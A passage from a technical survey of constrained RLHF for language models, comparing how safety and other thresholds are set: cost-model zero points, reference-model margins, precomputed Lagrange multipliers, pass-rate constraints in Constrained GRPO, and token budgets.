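Labelling it safe has probability $\sigma(-c(x,y))$, and $\sigma(s\,c(x,y))$ covers both cases. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because only its cost enters the loss.

These terms make the loss depend on any offset $f(x)$ added to every cost. The offset leaves the comparison term unchanged, but the label terms become $-\log\sigma(s\,[c+f])$. If a prompt has a harmful response with cost 1 and a safe one with cost −1, the two label terms add up to 0.63. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but raises the sum of the label terms to 2.15, because the safe response now has a cost of 2. For any given gap between the costs of a harmful response and a safe one, this sum is smallest when the two costs are equally far on either side of zero.

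When every response to a prompt has the same label, the labels determine the sign of the costs but not their size. If all the responses are safe, for example, lowering all their costs together always reduces the loss slightly. In practice, one network scores every prompt, so training on prompts with mixed labels also limits its scores on the others.

The model also relates each cost to the chance that an annotator calls the response harmful, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at −3. These probabilities may be off because the same network has to fit the comparisons.

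### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues relax their requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero to a limit on the average, which they write as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

Here $d$ is the negative of the cost limit (in the constrained problem above, it was the limit itself), so $d=3$ requires an average cost of −3 or lower. They describe $d$ as a way to control the probability of harmful responses.

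That control is indirect. Zero separates harmless from harmful for a single response, but policies with the same average cost can produce very different shares of harmful responses. If costs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, an average of 0 would leave half of the responses above zero, an average of −3 would leave 27%, and an average of −10 would leave about 2%. These shares would change with the spread or shape of the distribution.

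### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. It was suitable because it could give both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, had crowdworkers label and rank them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy under a cost limit. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added prompts based on successful attacks.

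Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% for the final model. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, rose by 238 points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, so it did not become safer by refusing everything. Each round used new prompts, new labels and new reward and cost models, so these gains are the result of the whole procedure and can't be attributed to the choice of zero.

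The cost model's accuracy is more direct evidence about the zero. Dai and colleagues also report how many pairs contain two safe responses, two harmful ones, or one of each. These counts give the share of responses labelled safe, counting a response once for each pair it appears in.

| Round | Responses labelled safe | Accuracy on safety labels | Accuracy on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 95.62% | 74.47% |
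| 2 | 70% | 84.54% | 76.07% |
| 3 | 89% | 85.88% | 74.17% |

In round 1, calling every response harmful would have been right about half the time, so the cost model's 95.62% accuracy is impressive. Its accuracy in round 3 was 85.88%, slightly below the 89% that calling every response safe would have achieved if the test data had the same mix of safe and harmful responses. The round 3 figure is therefore weak evidence that the zero was in the right place by then, although the cost model is still more useful than a constant answer, which would give training no direction.

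### Harmful responses hidden by the average

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the main weakness of an average limit "safety compensation". Suppose a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. Training puts little pressure on the model to correct this, because the multiplier falls while the average is below the limit. The researchers tested an average limit on a model whose average cost was already below it but nearly half of whose responses were harmful, and further training did not make the model safer.

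To fix this, they replace each cost with $\max(c,0)$ before averaging, so a very safe response counts as 0 and cannot offset a harmful one. In the example, the average becomes 2.5, which violates the limit.

If the rectified cost $\max(c,0)$ averages zero, practically no response has a positive cost, which is the strict requirement Dai and colleagues gave up. The standard Lagrangian theory requires some policy to have an average strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because the rectified cost is never negative. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the weight on the rectified cost as a penalty that increases, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains harmful responses and never decreases. Responses with a cost of zero or less train the policy only towards higher reward.

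In the earlier example with two responses, an ordinary limit of 0 left the policy choosing the harmful response A half the time. With rectified costs, response B has a cost of 0 instead of −1, and the odds of choosing A are $e^{2-\lambda}$. A weight of $\lambda = 5$ reduces the probability of A to about 5%, and a weight of 10 reduces it to 0.03%. The KL penalty keeps it from ever reaching zero.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on two models, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released.

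| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost at most 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

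The Safe RLHF rows support the objection, because average cost was far below zero for both models, yet 9% of one model's responses and 23% of the other's were above zero. (GPT-4's lower percentages don't show that it was stricter than the cost model, since it judged a largely different set of prompts.) The rectified method did better on every safety measure, and on Alpaca-7B its average reward rose by 1.01 while Safe RLHF's fell by 0.71.

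It is less clear how much of this comes from rectification. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared their method with a released model that Dai and colleagues had trained separately. For Llama 3.2, Peng and colleagues ran both methods themselves, but the rectified method also reached a much lower average cost. Safe RLHF with a tighter limit might have closed part of the gap, though wastefully, because a tighter average limit also rewards the policy for making safe responses even safer.

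Controlling the worst cases can greatly reduce reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines constrained reinforcement learning on simulated navigation and movement tasks, and measures the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Policies that met the limit on average could far exceed it on this measure. In some cases, reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. Control worked where a policy could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high in reward. A language model can nearly always refuse, which is usually safe, but on many prompts a refusal earns little reward.

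*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a condition on the whole distribution of costs. For every cost level, the trained policy should exceed that level no more often than the reference model does. This deals with the hidden harm, but the standard becomes the reference model instead of the labelled zero.

### Whether comparisons distort the zero

If labels fix the zero, a developer could drop the comparisons and train an ordinary classifier. Dai and colleagues tried this, using the classifier's logit (its output before conversion to a probability) as the cost. In GPT-4 evaluations, harmlessness improved far less than with the full cost model. A likely reason is that safe/harmful labels do not distinguish a slightly harmful response from an appalling one, so the policy gets little guidance on making appalling responses less harmful.

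Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that it is the comparisons that do the damage. In their example, one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge another safe response slightly more harmful. The comparisons raise the other response's cost $c$ and its safe label lowers it. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the two effects balance when

$$N\big(1-\sigma(c+0.9)\big) = K\,\sigma(c).$$

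With about two comparisons per label, the solution is $c=0.1$, which is on the harmful side. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs, or two per response, so Pandit and colleagues conclude that five responses are enough to put a safe one on the harmful side.

The example counts each label once per response, whereas the Safe RLHF loss counts it once for every pair the response appears in. Each comparison therefore adds a label term, so $N=K$ and the solution becomes $c=-0.45$. More generally, at $c=0$ the label term lowers the cost with a gradient of magnitude one half, while a comparison with a safer response of cost $c_1$ raises it with a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(c_1)$, which is below one half whenever $c_1$ is negative. So the comparisons alone can't raise a safe response's cost above zero if the safer responses have negative costs. The objection does apply if developers give the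 labels less weight.

Pandit and colleagues ran the Safe RLHF model on 1,000 of their own test prompts. Their own cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples, marked 786 of the responses safe, and human experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 safe, so it gave at least 620 safe responses a cost above zero. They attribute this to sensitivity to keywords, and give an example where the Safe RLHF cost model flagged a refusal that merely called an attack dangerous and unethical. But Peng and colleagues found that, on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, a Safe RLHF cost model scored 91% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. It seems that the zero is roughly right on familiar prompts but can be badly wrong on others.

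Pandit and colleagues also trained a policy with their classifier, and human judges preferred it to the Safe RLHF model, with win rates of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. This result does not overturn the ablation by Dai and colleagues, because Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model, its training data and the optimization method together and left separating the effects to future work. Pandit and colleagues' training objective penalizes $\max(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d,\,0)$, where $d$ is again the limit. The maximum is taken after averaging, so very safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

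### What moves the zero

Even an accurate cost model only reproduces its annotators' division between safe and unsafe responses, so a limit of zero sets different standards in different projects. The 14 categories include controversial political topics and lying, and a company with laxer rules would label more responses safe and get lower costs. Pandit and colleagues are stricter in one respect, since they label anything that could assist wrongdoing unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. Annotators working from the same guidelines also disagree. Those in the Safe RLHF project had passed a qualifying test that about 130 of 200 candidates failed, yet they agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time. None of this is a flaw if the rules are the ones the developer wants.

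The location of zero also depends on the mix of safe and harmful responses in the training data. Suppose a developer balances the dataset by randomly discarding half of the safe responses. The odds that a given kind of response has a harmful label double, so a well-fitted logistic classifier raises every score by $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Responses that were just below zero move above it, even though no label has changed. The scores of a cost model that also learns from comparisons should shift in the same direction.

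In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues regularized the cost model by adding 0.01 times the squared cost to the loss, which pulls all costs towards zero. For a safe response with one label term and one penalty term, the loss is then lowest at a cost of about −2.8, whereas without the penalty it would keep falling as the cost fell. The penalty seldom changes the sign of a single cost, but it can change an average because it shrinks costs far from zero more than those near it. This limits how far a very safe response can offset a harmful one. The penalty also changes how strict any limit other than zero is, including the −3 used in the later rounds.

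Labels become less consistent when the prompts include images. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the same kind of loss and a limit of zero to models that read both images and text. They found that annotators attended to different parts of an image and so disagreed about what was safe. So they graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. They didn't test how this affected the cost model's zero, but it helped a separate model that detects harmful content, which wrongly flagged 20% of safe content with graded labels, down from 47% with safe/unsafe labels.

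Their cost model put 66% of responses on the correct side of zero after training on 5,000 preference examples, 88% after 10,000 and 90% after 30,000. Adding more data of the same kind after the first 10,000 examples therefore corrected few of the remaining errors. Ji and colleagues also multiply the label terms by an adjustable weight. In the example from Pandit and colleagues, a weight below about 0.58 would give the safe response a cost above zero, so developers who lower this weight should check that zero still separates safe from unsafe responses.

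### Llama 2's measured cut-off

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes another way to use safety labels, without Lagrange multipliers. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and added a term based on safe/unsafe labels to the safety model's loss. The safety score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer responses, and 0.5 corresponds to a raw model output of zero. With the added term, the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

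Meta nevertheless set its cut-off at 0.15, where it had measured a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its safety test set. For every 100 unsafe responses in that set, 55 fell below the cut-off and were flagged, along with about 7 safe ones.

The policy's reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe responses or if the score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. Missing 45% of unsafe responses therefore mattered mainly on untagged prompts. The rule also applied to each response separately, so a very safe response could not make up for a harmful one.

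Developers who use a cost model could take the same measurement and still use a Lagrange multiplier. They would label a sample of the current policy's responses, compute precision and recall at several cut-offs, and subtract the chosen cut-off from every cost. The limit would still be zero, but they would know how often the cost model misclassified responses on either side of it. They would have to repeat this as the policy changed, just as Meta gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each round of tuning.

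## Setting thresholds as improvements over the reference model

Fixing a zero takes safety labels, and many preference datasets contain only comparisons. Comparisons cannot show how safe a response is in absolute terms, but they do show how much safer one response is than another. Huang and colleagues therefore state the threshold as a required improvement over the reference model. Write $r_1$ for the safety score, with higher scores for safer responses (a cost model's output with its sign flipped will do). The constraint is

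$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_1]\ \ge\ b,$$

where $b$ is the margin. With a margin of 0, the policy must be at least as safe as the reference model on average. A negative margin allows a limited loss of safety.

### Why the offset cancels

Suppose the safety model adds an offset $f(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$. The improvement is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1+f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_1+f]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_1]+\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_1].$$

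The offset depends only on the prompt, so its average over a set of prompts is the same whichever model writes the responses. It cancels when a developer subtracts the reference model's average reward from the policy's, as long as both averages cover the same prompts.

To turn an absolute threshold $\theta_1$ into a margin, one subtracts the reference model's average:

$$b=\theta_1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_1].$$

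Huang and colleagues call an absolute threshold and a margin over the reference model mathematically equivalent. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) calls the margin a different constraint. Both are right, because converting one form to the other keeps the permitted policies the same only while the safety model and the reference model stay fixed. If a developer switches to a safer reference model, the absolute threshold still requires the old level of safety, while the same margin requires a higher one.

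### Computing the multiplier before training

The usual methods adjust the multiplier during training, which can be unstable and requires fresh responses from the policy at every update. Huang and colleagues compute it before training, using only responses from the reference model.

Their method relies on the formula for the best policy at a given multiplier. Write $\bar r_1$ for the reference model's average safety score and $u=r_0+\lambda(r_1-\bar r_1-b)$ for the combined score. The best policy is $\pi_\lambda=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}/Z_\lambda(x)$, so for every response

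$$u-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x).$$

The average of the left side is the Lagrangian at its maximum. This maximum, as a function of $\lambda$, is the dual function:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_0+\lambda(r_1-\bar r_1-b)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Everything in the function is an average over the reference model's responses. The function is convex, and its slope is the improvement under $\pi_\lambda$ minus the margin. Gradient descent on it is therefore the usual update rule with the best policy recomputed at each step.

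In the earlier example with two responses, A has reward 2 and safety −1, B has reward 0 and safety +1, and the reference model's average safety is 0. With a margin of 0.5,

$$D(\lambda)=\ln\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{2-1.5\lambda}+\tfrac12 e^{0.5\lambda}\right).$$

This is 1.43 at $\lambda=0$, 0.50 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.43 at $\lambda=2$. The minimum is 0.37, at $\lambda\approx1.55$. The multiplier and best objective are the same as for a cost limit of −0.5, and finding them required no training.

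For a real language model, a developer samples many responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them with both reward models. For any trial value of $\lambda$, the developer weights each response to a prompt in proportion to $\exp((r_0+\lambda r_1)/\beta)$, and the weighted average of the safety scores predicts how safe the trained policy will be. Gradient descent then finds the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$.

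Huang and colleagues train the language model once, with that $\lambda$ fixed. For each pair of responses, they randomly label one as preferred, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the combined score $r_0+\lambda r_1$. They then train the model on these artificial preferences with the Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss, which doesn't require reinforcement learning. They call the whole procedure MoCAN. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this approach as more stable in practice than repeated updates.

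With several safety models, $D$ has one multiplier for each and remains convex. The best multipliers are unique unless some weighted sum of the safety scores depends only on the prompt. For example, if two safety models differ only by an offset, the data determine their total weight but not how to divide it between them. Huang and colleagues tested only one constraint.

The minimum of $D$ is also the highest achievable value of the main score minus the KL penalty at that margin. The same scored responses can be used for every margin and every $\beta$, so a developer can estimate how much each margin would lower this value before training.

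### Predicted and achieved improvements

Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with $\beta=0.1$. They scored responses with two models from the Safe RLHF project, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward and beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, and flipped the sign of the cost. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, computed a multiplier for each of eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4, and trained a model with each multiplier. They then scored two responses to every test prompt from each trained model.

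| Multiplier | Predicted improvement | Achieved improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, one of them at its edge. In the other two cases, the model became safer than predicted. For the three largest margins, the predictions are in the upper half of the interval, so they may have been slightly too optimistic.

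Judging by the multipliers, one more point of safety lowers the objective by about 0.5 points around an improvement of 1.2, and by about 2 points around 5.4. Adding up these losses between rows of the table gives a total loss of roughly 0.5 points for going from 0.09 to 1.20, and roughly 1.4 for the smaller step from 4.54 to 5.39. With a multiplier of 0.10, safety fell below the reference model's level (the negative margin), so training mainly for helpfulness made this model less safe. Interpolating between the first two rows gives a multiplier of about a third for keeping safety at the reference model's level.

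Huang and colleagues used the same cost model to define the margins and to score the results, so the table shows that training achieved the predicted scores but not that people would find the responses safer. As a partial check, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's. Larger multipliers again made the responses safer and less helpful. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods they compared, which included the released Safe RLHF model and DPO trained on a single kind of preference.

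The prediction also assumes that training can reach the best policy. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives the best of all probability distributions, but training can only produce those that the network can represent. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) argues that methods that compute the multiplier once in advance are therefore not optimal among the models that training can produce. The one-shot method has no step to correct a model that misses the threshold, so a developer should measure the improvement after training and be prepared to train again.

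### Margins without a reward model

Because the offset cancels, a developer can enforce a margin without training a separate safety model at all. Huang and colleagues call this version PeCAN. It begins by training one language model on the safety comparisons alone and another on the helpfulness comparisons alone, both with DPO. If the safety-trained model $\pi_s$ is optimal for its comparisons, the safety score is

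$$r_1(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_s(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_s(x).$$

The log probability ratio is easy to compute. The term with $Z_s(x)$ is hard to compute because it involves a sum over every possible response. An absolute threshold would require its value, but the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the threshold is a margin over the reference model. Without this term, the reference model's average score is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_s)$, which the developer can estimate from the reference model's responses. The remaining steps are the same as in MoCAN, with probability ratios in place of scores.

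PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 Turbo comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the preliminary models, whose probability ratios did not reflect the preferences accurately. They left PeCAN out of the comparison of predicted and achieved improvements because it has no safety model for measuring those improvements. Their experiments therefore show that PeCAN can trade helpfulness for safety, but not that it achieves the margin a developer sets.

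### Responses the reference model rarely writes

Large margins are harder to predict because the calculation can only reweight responses in the sample. With $\beta=0.1$, a one-point lead in the combined score multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the scores of the 128 responses to a prompt are spread over several points, nearly all the weight goes to the best one or two. If the reference model would write a better response once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 128 has only a 12% chance of containing one.

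When Huang and colleagues varied the amount of data, the multiplier for fairly large margins settled once they had about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, it came out too high, especially for large margins. This is probably because the safest response in a small sample is less safe, so it takes a larger multiplier to reach the same average. The trained model then tends to be safer and less helpful than the developer intended. If the margin exceeds what even the safest sampled responses can provide, the estimated multiplier grows without limit, even though a suitable policy may exist.

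Rare responses also make errors in the safety model more serious. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the true improvement can fall short of $b$ when the safety model is imperfect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in the score differences between pairs of the reference model's responses, and let $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which training changes a response's probability. The shortfall is at most

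$$\frac{1+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}}{\sqrt2}\;\varepsilon.$$

Errors in the offset have no effect, since $\varepsilon$ involves only differences. The factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is 1.4 if training changes nothing, 1.7 if the policy keeps only the safest half of the reference model's responses, and 7.8 if it keeps only the safest 1%. The safety model's accuracy on typical responses is therefore a worse guide to the true improvement as the margin grows. This is overoptimization again, and stating the threshold as a margin does not prevent it.

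### A weak starting point and an arbitrary scale

A margin guarantees an improvement, but the result may still be unsafe if the reference model was bad. If Huang and colleagues' reference model had an average cost of 6.24, as Alpaca-7B did in Peng and colleagues' tests, an improvement of 5.39 would still leave it at about 0.85, on the harmful side of zero. If the reference model is already very safe, a margin of 3 may sacrifice a lot of helpfulness for little benefit, or may be infeasible. If zero on the cost model reliably separates safe responses from harmful ones, a developer would do better to choose an absolute threshold and convert it to a margin, which still allows the multiplier to be computed in advance.

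The improvement that a margin requires also depends on the scale of the scores. If a safety model's scores were all doubled, a margin of 3 would require only half the improvement. Nor does a margin determine the win rate. A one-point lead on a single response corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, but a policy that gains 6 points on half the prompts and loses 4 on the other half also improves by 1 point on average, and it wins only about 51% of comparisons with the reference model.

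One solution is to apply the margin to a quantity with its own scale. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an algorithm that shortens a model's written reasoning, provided that accuracy falls no more than $\varepsilon$ below the reference model's. This is a margin of $-\varepsilon$ on the share of correct answers. Both models answer the same batch of questions at every step, so a difficult batch lowers both accuracies and does not look like a violation.

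Another solution is to state the margin as a share of the available improvement. Latham and Moharrami did this in an experiment with about 74,000 pairs of responses from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Their policy only had to choose between the two responses in each pair, and they maximised safety subject to a threshold on helpfulness. The reference policy had an average helpfulness score of −0.887. Always choosing the response with the higher helpfulness score would have raised this to about −0.545. They set the threshold 70% of the way from the first score to the second, at −0.647.

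Doubling every helpfulness score would double both the available improvement and the margin, so 70% would mean the same as before. The trained policy's average helpfulness score was −0.648 on the training data and −0.629 on the test data, while its average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Latham and Moharrami stress that 70% is a share of an estimated improvement, not a minimum standard with an outside justification. This share is also harder to define for a model that writes its own responses, because nobody knows the best achievable average. A developer could estimate it from the best of the sampled responses to each prompt, but the estimate would depend on the number of samples.

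### Allowing for errors in a fixed dataset

Latham and Moharrami's theory concerns a developer who has a fixed set of comparisons. Two groups judge the same pairs of responses, and the policy should serve the first group as well as possible while giving the second at least a threshold average reward. The developer fits a reward model to each group's judgements and minimises the dual function. With enough iterations, the policy falls short of the threshold by at most slightly more than the largest possible error in the second group's reward model.

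To rule out even this shortfall, the developer can raise the threshold by the error bound and find the multiplier by bisection. The resulting policy meets the original threshold under the group's true reward, at a confidence level chosen in advance. If the data are too poor to certify that any policy meets the raised threshold, the algorithm stops and reports this. The error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

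These guarantees use an absolute threshold, so the developer has to fix the zero of the reward. They also assume that the true rewards are linear in known features of the text and that the developer can compute exact averages over all possible responses. Computing these averages is realistic for choosing from a short list but not for free writing. In the experiment, Latham and Moharrami used an averaged multiplier and an improvised step size that their theorems do not cover. They extend the error bounds to several constraints, but the halving procedure works only for one.

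### Using the multiplier without training

Since the reference model's responses are enough to find the multiplier $\lambda$, a developer can also leave the model unchanged and use $\lambda$ to choose among its responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LARA. LARA finds $\lambda$ by minimising the same kind of dual function on a small set of prompts, then generates several responses to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

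LARA was tested on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Multipliers below the computed value (0.6 for Llama) violated the cost limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. According to the reward and cost models used for evaluation, LARA achieved the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the model unchanged, though Safe RLHF did better.

However, GPT-4o mini's ratings were nearly the same whether the multiplier was zero, the computed value or higher. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o mini does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the evaluation models. This explanation is plausible, but the multiplier could also be changing the models' scores more than it changes anything a reader would notice.

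LARA uses an absolute cost limit, but Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost models only on comparisons, which don't determine the zero point of the cost scale. They already sample from the reference model to find the multiplier, so with almost no extra computation they could average the cost of those samples and set the limit as an improvement over that average.

They also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The error bound is little help in choosing those numbers, because it contains a factor of $\tfrac12 e^{4M/\beta}$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of the combined score. With $M=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about $10^{17}$. Huang and colleagues' experiment with different sample sizes is a better guide.

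*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) computes the multiplier while the model generates text. Repeated gradient steps would be too slow, so the method replaces the dual function with a quadratic approximation, whose minimum has an explicit formula. The approximation can be poor far from the solution. In the example with two responses and a margin of 0.5, a quadratic approximation around $\lambda=0$ gives a multiplier of 3.0, almost twice the correct 1.55.

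## Setting thresholds as rates, probabilities or token counts

A margin over the reference model avoids the offset, but a developer must still decide how many points of a learned score to require. Some requirements need no learned score. A developer may want 99% of answers in a format that another program can read, or answers that average at most 2,000 tokens because longer ones cost too much to generate. These numbers mean the same thing in every project, and people can debate them without knowing anything about reward models.

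A threshold is a failure rate when the cost $c(x,y)$ is 1 for a response that fails a check and 0 for one that passes. The average cost is then the probability of failure, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le0.01$ means that at most 1% of responses fail. Every passing response counts the same, so very safe responses can't offset harmful ones, as they can when the limit is on a cost model's average score.

### Pass rates in Constrained GRPO

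*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adds constraints of this kind to GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict rewards.

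Their multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to one:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_R=1-\sum_k\lambda_k.$$

The algorithm adjusts $z_k$ so that $\lambda_k$ rises while responses fail check $k$ more often than the threshold allows. One constraint can receive nearly all the weight, but no weight can grow without limit.

GRPO's standardising step can interfere with these weights. The obvious approach is to combine the reward and the costs using the multipliers and then standardise the total. Girgis and colleagues show that the effective weight on each standardised component is then

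$$\frac{\lambda_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of component $j$ within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined score. Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 2 in a group of 16 responses, and one response fails a check. The failure cost then has a standard deviation of 0.24, so with equal multipliers the main reward counts about eight times as much as the constraint. The constraint's multiplier would have to reach 0.89 for the two to count equally. Because $\sigma_S$ differs between groups, the same multipliers also have more force on some prompts than on others.

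Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so the multipliers set the relative weights directly. They concede that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. A multiplier therefore no longer measures how fast the best achievable objective falls as its threshold tightens.

One experiment compared the two approaches in a simple grid game, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery no more than 1% of the time. Combining first made both failure rates fall almost to zero early on and stay there, even though the multipliers were small. Standardising first made the failure rates rise towards the permitted 1%, so the agent used the freedom the thresholds allowed.

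The distortion went in the opposite direction when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a simulated car. One constraint required the car to stay on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. With the combined score, compliance stayed below 99% throughout training, even though the constraint's multiplier had risen almost to its maximum of 1. With separate standardising, compliance improved within about the first 1,000 steps.

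### Thresholds met in training and missed in testing

The language experiments used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The main reward was for short answers. The constraints required 99% of answers to follow a set format, 99% to give an integer, and a certain share to be correct. The correctness threshold was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest, because too high a threshold would have been infeasible for a weaker model.

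Girgis and colleagues report that training met all of these thresholds on the training problems. The test results were lower:

| Model size | Correctness threshold | Correct | Right format | Integer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |

They call this shift small, which is true for format and integers in the two larger models, but the largest model got 11.3% of problems wrong under a threshold that allowed 5%. Training had gone through the same problems four times, so the model had probably overfitted to some of them, making its training pass rate a poor guide to its performance on new ones. A developer who cares about performance in use should measure the rate on problems kept out of training. The driving model also missed its 99% target on a deliberately difficult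 test, staying on the drivable area in 93% of real scenes and 83% of synthetic ones.

The results depended on the algorithm as well as the threshold. When the researchers combined the scores before standardising them, the largest model answered only 73.1% of test problems correctly, and its answers were less than half as long. PPO with Lagrange multipliers did slightly better than Constrained GRPO on the largest model (89.1%) but much worse on the middle one (64.2%).

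The different correctness thresholds show that even when a threshold has a clear unit, such as 95% correct, someone still has to guess whether a given model can reach it. Girgis and colleagues name this as a limitation and warn that one infeasible constraint can stop progress on the others. They suggest adapting the thresholds during training.

### A budget of tokens

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) constrains the average length of a response, since models trained to reason often write far more than they need to. The constraint is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]\le B$, where $L$ is the number of tokens in a response and $B$ is a budget that a developer can work out from the time and computing power available. The main reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

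The textbook method subtracts $\lambda(L-B)/B$ from each response's reward. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the model soon collapsed into extremely short, useless outputs, probably partly because they apply GRPO's standardising step to the combined reward. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and standardising turns those differences into full-sized advantages however small $\lambda$ is.

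They therefore train the policy on a clipped cost,

$$c=\max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right),$$

which is zero for every response within the budget. The multiplier still follows the ordinary average length $\bar L$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\lambda+\eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\Big),\,0,\,\Lambda\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Lambda$ is a ceiling. Peng and colleagues clipped harm costs in the same way to stop safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. With tokens, offsetting is welcome, since a hard problem may need a long answer and an easy one can make up for it.

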